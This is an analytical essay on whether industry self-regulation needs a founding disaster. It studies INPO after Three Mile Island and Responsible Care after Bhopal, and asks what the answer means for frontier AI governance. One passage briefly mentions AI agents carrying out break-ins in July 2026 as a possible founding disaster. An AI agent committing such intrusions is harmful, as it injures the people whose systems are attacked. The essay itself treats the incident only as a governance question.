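# Does effective industry self-regulation need a founding disaster? The historical record and frontier AI

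## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Industry self-regulation means that firms in an industry set, monitor or enforce rules for themselves, usually through a shared body such as a trade association. Much of it directly benefits the firms. Derivatives dealers, for instance, use standard contracts that their own association wrote because a common form saves time and argument. Other schemes exist to stop an industry from harming outsiders. These are harder to explain because the members pay for precautions that mostly benefit other people.

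Two American safety schemes are the usual examples. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, and US chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, two scholars of regulation, wrote in 1997 that self-regulation probably works best where an industry's leaders believe the industry's prosperity or survival depends on it, and they called these two industries the "best examples". *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (Omarova, 2011) discusses the same two cases. Omarova, a law professor, wanted banks to take collective responsibility for preventing financial crises, and looked for what had led competing firms to accept limits on themselves. Omarova identified a crisis of public confidence, typically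 after a major disaster, as one important factor.

This is easily generalized into the claim that an industry will not regulate itself seriously until a disaster frightens it into doing so. The claim matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons for AI companies from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power. If such schemes need a disaster to get started, those lessons may be of little use to an industry that has not had one.

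### Three readings of the claim

In that loose form, the claim could mean that a disaster is necessary, so that no industry achieves serious self-regulation without one. One sound counterexample would refute this. It could also mean that a disaster is sufficient, which one disaster followed by little self-regulation would refute. Or a disaster may only raise the odds, as smoking raises the odds of lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

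Omarova takes the probabilistic position. Besides public pressure after a disaster, she lists other factors that can help self-regulation emerge, including active campaign groups, the threat of government rules, close ties among the firms, committed leaders, and a belief that business as usual would ruin everyone. Even all of these together, she says, do not guarantee an effective scheme. She deliberately leaves open how well INPO and Responsible Care work, so her argument is about how schemes begin and can't show that even those begun in earnest achieve much.

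The probabilistic reading is the most plausible of the three and the hardest to test. INPO and Responsible Care cannot settle it, because scholars chose them as cases where a scheme had followed a disaster. A fair test also needs disasters that led to no scheme and schemes that no disaster preceded. It must also account for confounders, factors that make two things occur together although neither causes the other. Inherent danger is an obvious candidate, because a hazardous industry is more likely to have a disaster and also has more reason to regulate itself. In a chapter on the environmental codes of US trade associations, Nash found such codes only in industries that citizens and government thought lacking in self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe, a reputation an industry can get without a disaster.

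Regulatory threat is the prospect that government will impose rules if the industry does not act. It is part of an accident's effect if the accident created it, but a rival explanation for self-regulation if it already existed.

### Why rivals find it hard to police themselves

Outsiders can seldom see how careful a firm is, so they judge it partly by its industry. Firms in the same industry therefore share a reputation, and one firm's accident damages public trust in all of them. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), a study of the US chemical industry, collects examples from other trades. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, and a recall by one drug company lowered the share prices of fifty rivals by about 1 per cent.

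How much reputation firms share depends on what customers can see. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that buyers can already compare how often rival chatbots make things up, so much of a developer's reputation for everyday reliability is its own. But Trout, who works for an AI insurance underwriter, expects the damage from a rare, severe accident, an "AI Three Mile Island", to fall on every developer.

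Shared reputation gives firms a common interest in safety, but it also encourages free riding, in which a firm benefits from other firms' safety efforts without sharing the cost. Suppose ten firms make the same hazardous product. A set of safeguards costs each firm $10 million a year and lowers its yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident costs the firm at fault $500 million. It also costs each of the other nine $200 million in lost customers, more expensive insurance and tighter rules.

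A firm that installs the safeguards saves itself an expected $5 million a year (1 per cent of $500 million), which is half of what it pays. Its nine rivals together save $18 million (1 per cent of nine times $200 million). The industry therefore saves $23 million for every $10 million it spends, but no firm has a reason to spend it. The table gives one firm's yearly gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with a world in which no firm installs the safeguards.

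| | The other nine install safeguards | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm installs them | +13 | −5 |
| This firm does not | +18 | 0 |

The firm is $5 million better off without the safeguards, whatever the others do. All ten firms reason this way, so none adopts the safeguards, and each misses out on the $13 million it would have gained if everyone had paid for them.

Good intentions would not fully solve this problem. Trout adds that even altruists face the "unilateralist's curse". When more well-meaning actors each decide alone with imperfect knowledge, it is more likely that one of them will misjudge the danger and go ahead with something harmful.

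Another difficulty in founding a scheme is adverse selection, in which weak entry rules tend to attract the firms with the most to hide. Membership makes a firm look respectable, which careless firms need more than careful ones do. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested this on about 1,500 US chemical firms and found that those with high toxic emissions for their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Such a scheme may end up protecting from scrutiny the firms it ought to correct.

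Self-regulation is still possible. A very large firm may suffer so much from a bad industry reputation that it pays for safeguards even while others free ride. King and Lenox give the chemical company DuPont as an example. Small groups also sustain cooperation more easily than large ones, which may matter for frontier AI, where there are few leading firms.

### How a disaster could change the sum

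In the example the firms knew what a rival's accident would cost them. Before any serious accident has happened they can only guess. Suppose they guess $20 million each instead of $200 million. On that guess, safeguards at all ten firms would leave each of them $3.2 million a year worse off, and a shared scheme looks like a waste of money. Then one firm has a disaster, the others watch their own customers leave, and the guess rises to $200 million. The same scheme is now worth $13 million a year to every firm. (It breaks even at a guess of about $56 million.)

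A disaster does not, however, change the temptation to shirk. A firm that quietly skips the safeguards still gains $5 million a year, so the scheme must make skipping them cost more than that. If inspectors catch only half of the shirkers, the penalty must exceed $10 million. A disaster can therefore persuade an industry to set up a shared body without giving any member an incentive to obey it, which is one reason to doubt that disaster alone is sufficient.

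A disaster may enlarge the shared loss as well as reveal it, because a frightened public reacts more strongly to the next mishap. Barnett and King measured this by following the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal. An average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share price before Bhopal, about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and a negligible amount afterwards.

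This is good evidence that a disaster can tie firms' fortunes more closely together, but weaker evidence about why the firms acted. Barnett and King call themselves "agnostic" on whether losses of this size drove the chemical companies to act, and think fear of a much larger accident was part of the reason.

### Four tests of substance

Symbolic self-regulation improves an industry's image without changing what its firms do. Substantive self-regulation has binding standards, inspection by someone other than the firm, penalties for failure, and measured improvement. Each of these can fail in ways that are easy to miss.

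A standard can be compulsory and still demand very little. King and Lenox observed that the Responsible Care codes specified which activities members had to carry out but let them choose their own targets. A firm could meet a requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

Inspection matters because a firm that assesses itself has an incentive to be lenient. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems while they are in use and rates self-regulation without independent certification the weakest, partly because some technical guarantees cannot be relied on until a trusted third party vouches for them. That rating does not cover industry schemes that use accredited laboratories or independent auditors. The test here requires slightly less than full independence, because inspectors employed by the industry can satisfy it if they do not answer to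 the firm they are inspecting.

Scholars disagree about whether self-regulation needs penalties. Many economists hold that a scheme without explicit sanctions will fail, for the reasons in the example above. Others answer that embarrassment before one's peers, new professional norms and the spread of good practice can have the same effect. King and Lenox compared these views and concluded that sanctions are needed, at least for the chemical industry of the early 1990s. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to combine against one another, also limits how far a trade association can punish its members.

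Measured improvement is the most demanding test. Disasters are too rare for counting them to show much about any one firm, so researchers need a substitute measure that varies from year to year. King and Lenox used toxic emissions, and they compared members of Responsible Care with non-members because a whole industry may be growing cleaner for other reasons. Share prices are not a suitable measure because they also depend on outsiders' confidence. Barnett and King suggest that Responsible Care may have raised that confidence through plant tours and better communication, whether or not the plants became safer.

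### Self-regulatory organisations

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. SROs that work under a government agency differ considerably from those that don't. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the main features of a supervised SRO: firms must belong, the industry funds it, and the agency can direct it or veto its decisions. Its rules have the force of law, and a firm that objects to a ruling can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Thomas's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Agencies' powers vary. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules, whereas the federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard but, according to Thomas, cannot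 impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate.

A purely private body has no such backing, so firms can decline to join it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that some nuclear start-ups were inclined not to join INPO. Compulsory membership prevents this form of free riding, and a statute can also exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law.

Supervision makes an SRO less clearly a case of *self*-regulation. Omarova describes the securities SROs as in effect quasi-governmental, doing laborious work that the SEC has handed to them. Private bodies also rarely operate without some state power behind them. Trout notes that the federal nuclear regulator can revoke an operator's licence when pressure from the industry fails. Still, a body that a legislature imposes after a disaster is poor evidence of what firms will do voluntarily, even if it passes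 all four tests.

### Pre-accident industries

An industry is pre-accident if it has had no catastrophe of its own. It may still have had serious incidents, including warning shots, which show a danger clearly but do far less harm than a catastrophe.

A founding disaster is an accident that leads an industry to create a self-regulatory body or to turn a weak one into a strong one. Whether frontier AI has had one is open to dispute. In December 2025 Trout wrote that no rare, severe AI accident had yet occurred, and argued that the industry could build its safety regime in advance, whereas nuclear power had built its own in reaction. AI agents carried out break-ins in July 2026, but at the end of that month Thomas still urged action "before a crisis forces something worse", which implies that the crisis had not yet happened. However, a low toll would not rule out the break-ins as a founding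 disaster. Three Mile Island is the standard example of one, and by Omarova's account it injured nobody, though the clean-up cost more than $1 billion.

That definition risks being circular because it picks out accidents by what followed them. If an event counts as a disaster *because* a strong scheme came after it, the "necessary" reading is impossible to refute. The severity of an event has to be judged on the harm and alarm it caused, before looking at how the industry responded. This judgement matters a great deal for frontier AI. A strong industry body founded after the July break-ins would be another case of disaster coming first if the break-ins count as a disaster, but a counterexample to the claim that an industry needs one if they were only a warning shot.

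## Nuclear power: Three Mile Island and INPO

Three Mile Island would barely count as a disaster if judged only by physical harm. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at one of the Pennsylvania plant's two reactors. A valve opened to relieve the rising pressure and then stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. As cooling water drained away, they misread their instruments as showing too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, but for days officials could not say whether more would follow, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave.

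The alarm did lasting damage to the industry. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace 2011), a set of slides by a former nuclear executive, reports that utilities cancelled 100 planned reactors after the accident and that the government licensed no new project for 32 years. The accident does not explain all of this, because demand for electricity had slowed and utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s. But public fear and financial loss on this scale would make the accident a disaster regardless of how the industry responded.

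### Earlier warnings

Four years before Three Mile Island, in March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle flame to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam that sealed a wall. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged some 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Its operators improvised with other pumps to keep the core under water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had opened as the federal safety regulator two months earlier, responded with new fire-protection requirements, but the utilities did not create a common body to inspect one another's plants.

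Another warning more closely resembled the later accident. In September 1977, at an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The utilities cooperated on safety before 1979. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) points out that they had already set up the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose work included safety research. But joint research does not require a company to open its plant to rivals or accept a poor rating from them. Neither Browns Ferry nor the Ohio incident had led the utilities to inspect and rate one another's plants.

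### Founded within months

INPO's founders described its origins to the NRC in March 1980, in a hearing recorded in *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (NRC, 1980). William Lee, the president of Duke Power and INPO's first chairman, dated the idea to April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident. He admitted that the utilities had until then equated safety with obeying the regulations. The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, an undated plan from before the institute opened, proposed a staff of 200, an annual budget of $11 million and about six teams to evaluate every plant in the country, probably once a year.

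President Carter had meanwhile appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its report at the end of October 1979, the commission traced the operators' mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. It recommended that a single administrator replace the NRC's five commissioners. It also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and suggested that the newly created INPO might do this.

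That wording matters because a common account reverses the order of events. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the utilities incorporated INPO before Carter's panel published its final report, which fits Lee's dates. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), for example, instead says INPO was formed on the panel's recommendation. The utilities did not wait for the panel's instructions, but they acted while it was still deciding what to say about them, under a regulatory threat that the accident had created.

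The utilities joined quickly. By March 1980, 54 of the 64 eligible companies had paid their dues and none had refused. Dues were about $39,000 per company, plus the same amount per plant site and half that per reactor, so a company with one two-reactor plant owed roughly $117,000. In the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, attributes the founding partly to Lee's leadership and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

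### How INPO works

INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026, describes how INPO now evaluates plants. A team visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, the team has usually had 18 to 25 members, some on loan from other utilities. Utilities expected to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The team watches crews respond to simulated emergencies and, when possible, observes refuelling, start-ups and drills. It compares what it sees with INPO's written standards, which range from maintenance and fire protection to the behaviour of senior managers. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's operating data for signs of decline.

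At the end, the team scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and reports the result to the company's chief executive in person. The company must correct the problems, and INPO checks that it does. INPO also provides a mechanism that the industry lacked in 1977. It analyses accidents and near misses across the industry, and its two most serious grades of report contain recommendations that every member must act on. Later teams test whether the changes worked.

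These inspectors do not answer to the plant they inspect, but INPO as a whole answers to the industry. The chief executives of member companies sit on its board. Taylor and Wolak report that the founders first wanted outside directors but dropped the idea because they feared the industry would not accept such a board as legitimate. Outsiders sit on an advisory council instead.

Once a year the chief executives meet in a closed session and see how their plants rank. One of them described the meeting to Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, in an interview quoted by Taylor and Wolak. INPO's president showed the utilities' ratings by name, starting with the executives whose utilities were rated one, who received praise and a plaque. Those rated three sat passively. Those rated four and five were uneasy "to say the least" after frank discussion of their problems. The executive called the method "management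 by embarrassment" and thought it worked because chief executives are competitive and hate to look bad in front of their peers.

INPO also accredits utilities' training programmes for their staff. A separate board makes the accreditation decisions, reviews each programme every six years, and can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC to deal with training. According to the National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment*, a late-1980s panel study, the NRC let INPO take the lead in writing the criteria and accrediting the programmes, and only reviewed INPO's work.

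The link to insurance took longer to build. In 1980 the utilities were founding a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to pay for replacement electricity after an accident. Under the planned policy, payments would start six months after the accident, at $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second, or about $156 million in all. The premium would be about $1.7 million a year per reactor. Members would also have to pay extra if one of them had an accident, so each had a financial reason to care how well the others ran their plants.

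INPO's founders wanted to make membership a condition of this insurance, but their lawyers warned that this could raise antitrust problems, so they settled for a looser link between the two. By 1984, NEIL required Philadelphia Electric, a customer, to let it read INPO's evaluations. According to Wallace, a plant's rating now affects both its premium and its coverage.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant. If a member does not respond, INPO's head approaches the company's chief executive, then its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Taylor and Wolak write that this pressure has several times led a company to shut a plant, delay a start-up or change its management.

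After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied part of this system and also sends peers to review plants. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, whose members include companies in Canada, China, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. WANO is a second case of nuclear operators organising themselves after a disaster, but a weaker one, because they already had INPO as a model.

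### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known case of INPO enforcing its judgement on a reluctant member. Taylor and Wolak, drawing on Rees, describe a stalemate between INPO and the company's managers that lasted until an industry panel condemned the managers and the board of directors forced them out. They add that industry observers often cite the case as the first proof that INPO could hold a company to account.

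A letter of 11 January 1988 complicates the story. In it, INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed the events for a committee of the company's board. In its covering letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), the company accepted that Peach Bottom had a record of problems and that management had responded inadequately.

As early as December 1984, INPO's evaluators reported that performance was declining and that supervisors were unwilling to enforce standards. They returned ahead of schedule a year later and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate told the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 met with him privately. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by licensed operators. INPO's next evaluation, in October, raised the rating only to 4.

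None of this was enough. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to improve conduct in the control room. When their complaints to management achieved nothing, they told the NRC what the operators were doing. On 31 March 1987, 27 months after INPO's first serious warning, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games, rubber-band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

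INPO's pressure reached the top of the company only then. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In its plan, the company mostly blamed the operators, and in August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that management had not changed its basic approach. In September, the NRC's commissioners rejected the company's explanation, and INPO again rated the plant 5.

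Pate complained in the January letter that the company had scapegoated its operators while nobody at headquarters had answered for the failure. Pate asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. The senior managers retired early. By the time the company reported on its progress to the NRC, it had a new chairman and chief executive. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

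INPO correctly identified the problem and who was responsible for it, but for more than two years it could not get the company to fix it through ratings and private letters. The executives could no longer ignore their peers' opinion of them after the NRC had closed the plant. The case is good evidence that INPO made the NRC more effective, but only weak evidence that it could have succeeded alone.

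### What stood behind INPO

Government power over reactors long predated INPO. Congress had required commercial reactors to have federal licences since 1954, and the NRC inherited the power to suspend or revoke those licences when it opened in 1975. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling and noted, among other features of the nuclear industry, its complete reliance on government permission.

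Reactor operators also already shared liability for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a reactor's owner could owe the public after an accident and made the government responsible for part of the bill. A 1975 amendment began to shift the government's part to the industry. If the damage exceeds the owner's insurance, every operator must contribute up to a set limit for each reactor it runs. The limit was $5 million at first, Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, and it is now about $158 million. Ordinary insurance covered the claims from Three Mile Island, so the other operators paid nothing.

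Price-Anderson gives each operator a reason to worry about the others, but it also limits what they would all have to pay. A catastrophe could do far more damage than that, and the National Academies panel concluded that utilities therefore could not see the risk quite as the public does. In 1979, $5 million per reactor was also small compared with the loss of a whole business. The fear that the public would turn against nuclear power probably mattered more.

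Unlike most firms, utilities in 1979 were also regional monopolies, and state commissions set their prices to cover reasonable costs. Carter urged those commissions to let utilities promptly recover what they spent on safety. A utility that can add the cost of safeguards to its customers' bills has much less reason to free ride.

The licensing power, the shared liability and the regulated prices were already in place when Browns Ferry burned, but the utilities still founded nothing like INPO. This is the best reason to think that Three Mile Island led them to create it, because the industry and its dangers were much the same before and after the accident. But an industry without those three conditions might have a similar disaster and end up with a much weaker self-regulatory body.

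### Performance since 1979

The industry's record improved greatly. A standard measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Taylor and Wolak put the average for all US reactors at under 50 per cent in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Wallace gives 63 per cent for a typical plant in the 1980s and 91 per cent in 2011. Over the same period, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year at each plant to none, and workers' exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

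Progress took time and has been uneven. According to Wallace, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. In its chapter for the NRC, INPO reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows. It also reports that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving the number of serious equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level. INPO states that safety systems have become measurably more reliable and more often available, but gives no figures.

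Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the result, and a high capacity factor is a sign of profit as much as of safety. A well-run plant breaks down less often, but a reckless one can also produce a lot of electricity by putting off repairs. A statistical study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, summarised by Taylor and Wolak, is a better test. It estimated the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage at any given moment. That risk fell significantly after Three Mile Island, faster than it had been falling before, and most at the plants where it had been highest. Peer pressure ought to affect those plants most, although a stricter regulator would presumably have concentrated on them too.

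### Rees's explanation

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the fullest account of why INPO worked. The title comes from Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, who told other utility heads that each licence holder was "a hostage of every other licensee". After Three Mile Island, they believed that one more bad accident at any plant could end the industry. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation. INPO gave the industry a shared idea of what a good operator does, rather than a set of minimum rules, and members put pressure on those who fell short of it.

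Peer pressure helped counter the temptation to shirk, which shared fear does not remove. Because of the closed session, poor performance hurt an executive personally even when it still profited the company.

Taylor and Wolak add that the fear was reasonable because nuclear power is replaceable. Coal and gas plants can also make electricity, so a government that has lost patience can shut every reactor, as some European countries decided to do after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks feel no such threat because no country can do without a financial sector.

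Ellis lists conditions that helped INPO and that other industries may not share: a single transforming event, companies that seldom competed with one another, almost identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect. Companies could let peers walk through their control rooms because they had little proprietary information to protect.

### Did the regulator or the market do the work?

Federal regulation tightened as INPO began work. At the hearing in March 1980, Lee complained about the number of orders and proposals coming from the NRC, including a draft plan that would have taken an estimated 13,000 person-years to carry out. The tighter regulation may have made the plants safer while INPO got the credit. Peach Bottom gives this objection some support.

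One reply is that INPO and the NRC looked at different things. The National Academies panel observed that federal regulation of how utilities organised and managed themselves was limited, and INPO concentrated on that area. It had identified management's failings at Peach Bottom in 1984. The NRC also came to depend on INPO for training, and Taylor and Wolak note that some commentators think the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO. If so, INPO is responsible for part of what looks like the NRC's success. No study can fully separate their effects, because every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO and was subject to the NRC. The evidence supports crediting them jointly, and Ellis himself described self-regulation as "not sufficient".

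The argument that the electricity market improved reactor performance rests on changes in ownership and pricing. Taylor and Wolak count 45 companies operating American reactors in 1995 and 25 when they wrote, as mergers brought plants under more experienced managers. From the late 1980s, some states rewarded utilities for running their reactors more of the time. Nuclear plants in many regions later began selling into competitive wholesale markets, where every idle hour cost the owner money. Several studies found that this move to competitive markets raised capacity factors further.

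The fall in unplanned outages that David and his colleagues reported in 1996 cannot have been caused by competitive wholesale markets, which had not yet opened in most of the country. Those markets may well explain much of the later rise in capacity factors, which is another reason not to treat that rise as proof of INPO's success.

Competition can also work against safety. During the Texas heat of summer 2011, the wholesale price of electricity reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. At that price a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $3 million an hour, so its owner has a strong incentive to postpone a shutdown that safety requires. Taylor and Wolak warn of this danger at ageing plants.

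### Secrecy

INPO does not publish its ratings or its reports on individual plants, so outsiders cannot check whether a plant deserved a grade of 1 or whether INPO went easy on a powerful member. The founders had expected more openness. In 1980 INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, told the NRC that the written results would be "part of the public record", and Lee said that every utility he had spoken to would publish its own results.

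INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the language so tactful that they seemed to hold back criticism, because chief executives were nervous about what a blunt report might do to them. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and Ellis has said the change made discussion of problems more candid. This is a serious defence of confidentiality, since an inspection is of little use if it finds only what the company is willing to publish.

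INPO's secrecy is also incomplete. The insurer reads the reports. NRC staff may observe some evaluations if the utility agrees, and they receive part of INPO's operating data. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO undertakes to make sure the NRC is told.

These arrangements let the regulator and the insurer check individual plants, but they do not let the public or independent researchers judge INPO itself. This matters when INPO may have missed a problem, such as the badly corroded reactor lid that inspectors found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Pate's letter on Peach Bottom is one of the few detailed records of INPO's judgement that outsiders can read. He marked it private and confidential, but it became public through the NRC's files after a freedom-of-information request.

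## Chemicals: Bhopal and Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a far deadlier disaster than the nuclear industry, but its American programme took longer to start and had much weaker checks. On the night of 2 December 1984, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, central India, owned by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The liquid heated up, the rising pressure opened a safety valve, and gas spread over the city while people slept. The tank's refrigeration had already been switched off, and the equipment meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas was out of service or inadequate.

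Houses stood almost at the factory gate. Environment Canada's *Bhopal Aftermath Review* (1986) reports that the alarm came several hours late and that doctors did not get information about antidotes until about a day after the leak. Estimates of deaths in the immediate aftermath range from 2,500 to 10,000 (Jones, *Corporate Killing*, 2016), and many survivors had lasting injuries.

The disaster happened in India, but it also damaged the industry's reputation in North America. Dow Canada had already learned from a survey in the early 1980s that its reputation depended partly on that of other chemical companies (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop 2004, *Responsible Care*). People living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, but those further away judged it by what they thought of chemical companies in general, so running its own plants well did little for its image among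 them.

### What Canada had before Bhopal

The Canadian industry had started work on Responsible Care before Bhopal. Its trade association, now the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (CIAC), wrote a voluntary one-page policy statement under that name in 1979. Public trust had been falling since 1976, when a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin over the countryside. In November 1979 a train carrying chlorine and other chemicals derailed in Mississauga, near Toronto. Nobody died, but more than 200,000 people had to leave their homes. The derailment spurred a federal law on the transport of dangerous goods in 1980, but the association's statement remained voluntary.

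A dozen companies signed the statement in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might treat it as the standard of care after an accident. Meanwhile, the government had asked 12 industry leaders to study the government's role in regulating the industry, and their February 1984 report included guiding principles. By the time of Bhopal, 96 per cent of members had signed the first version of the programme, according to CIAC's own *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, though signing committed a company to very little.

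The obligations came after Bhopal. Moffet and colleagues write that the association made the commitment a condition of membership in 1984, but CIAC's *Responsible Care timeline* (2025) places the unanimous vote at a special meeting in January 1985. The later date is more specific and fits a disaster that happened in December 1984. The association also surveyed its members' safety audits and wrote a standard procedure for assessing plants. Six task forces then drafted codes of practice and submitted them to a panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates. Each code went through an average of six or seven drafts, and the finished codes contained 152 requirements.

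The programme's name, its principles and most of the signatures therefore came before Bhopal, while compulsory membership and the codes came after. The Canadians already had the idea, but Bhopal strengthened their scheme enough to count as its founding disaster.

The industry's quick move to a compulsory scheme after Bhopal is good evidence that the disaster made a difference, at least to the timing. The industry might have written the codes anyway, since the government was already reviewing its law on toxic substances, companies feared regulation as extensive as that in the United States, and a 1984 opinion poll had shown wide public distrust. But these pressures had been building for years and had led only to a voluntary statement.

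### Adoption in the United States

American companies' first response to Bhopal was narrower. By February 1986 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), had a programme to help plants inform their neighbours about chemical hazards and plan with them for emergencies. Environment Canada recommended that Canadian companies copy the programme.

The CMA took up Responsible Care as a whole in 1988, after the Canadians presented it. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, according to King and Lenox, which is why some sources give 1988 and others 1989. The Americans took about four or five years to do what the nuclear operators had done within months.

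The delay makes it harder to attribute the programme to Bhopal alone, because public opinion continued to worsen. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and in a 1987 survey almost every CMA member ranked the industry's public image as its first or second problem. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, cites a count of 17 American accidents between 1964 and 1989 in which the chemicals released exceeded those at Bhopal in volume and toxicity, though none killed nearly as many people. The industry had many warnings at home, but executives kept mentioning Bhopal.

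### What members promised and who checked

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with local communities, pollution, the prevention of explosions and leaks, workers' health, transport, and customers' safe use of products. A company had to adopt them to belong to the CMA, but it set its own targets for improvement.

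At first, each member company assessed its own progress on the codes every year, its chief executive signed the result, and the CMA received a copy. The CMA wrote in one publication that companies should "move at the pace that's right for them". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had not done so by 2000. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No inspectors visited the plants, whereas INPO sent teams to every reactor.

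Canada moved to outside checks much sooner. The first verification visits took place in 1993, and Moffet and colleagues date the general system to 1994. According to the Chemical Institute of Canada's *Responsible Care*, a typical team consists of someone with industry experience, an independent expert and a community representative. Teams return every three years, and CIAC's *2018 Responsible Care Report* (2019) states that the association publishes each team's report on its website. INPO, by contrast, keeps its reports private.

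The Canadian association also asked one company to leave because it was not carrying out the required public outreach. But membership did not guarantee that a company obeyed the law. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty a court had imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws. The association treated violations as warnings and judged each case separately. It had a practical reason not to expel offenders quickly, because it would lose its influence over a company whose next accident would still hurt all the others.

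The American association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, made certification by an outside auditor compulsory in 2002. The auditor judged whether a company's management system met the programme's requirements. This addressed the lack of inspection, but the auditors did not enforce a limit on emissions, so a company with a sound management system could still pollute heavily.

### The right-to-know law of 1986

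Congress responded to Bhopal before the CMA adopted Responsible Care. In August 1985 a leak from another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which required local authorities to plan for chemical accidents and manufacturers to report annually how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The government publishes these figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory.

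A plant with at least ten full-time employees had to report if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The first reports covered 1987 and became public in 1989, the year CMA members ratified Responsible Care. Neighbours, journalists and investors could now see which plants released the most, so a company had a reason to cut its emissions whether or not it belonged to the programme.

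Toxic emissions from the whole chemical industry, weighted by how dangerous each substance is, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. The timing alone doesn't show that Responsible Care caused the fall, because Bhopal and public reporting affected members and non-members alike, and in 1990 Congress ordered stricter controls on hazardous air pollutants. Public reporting did, however, provide the data for comparing members with non-members.

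### King and Lenox's comparison

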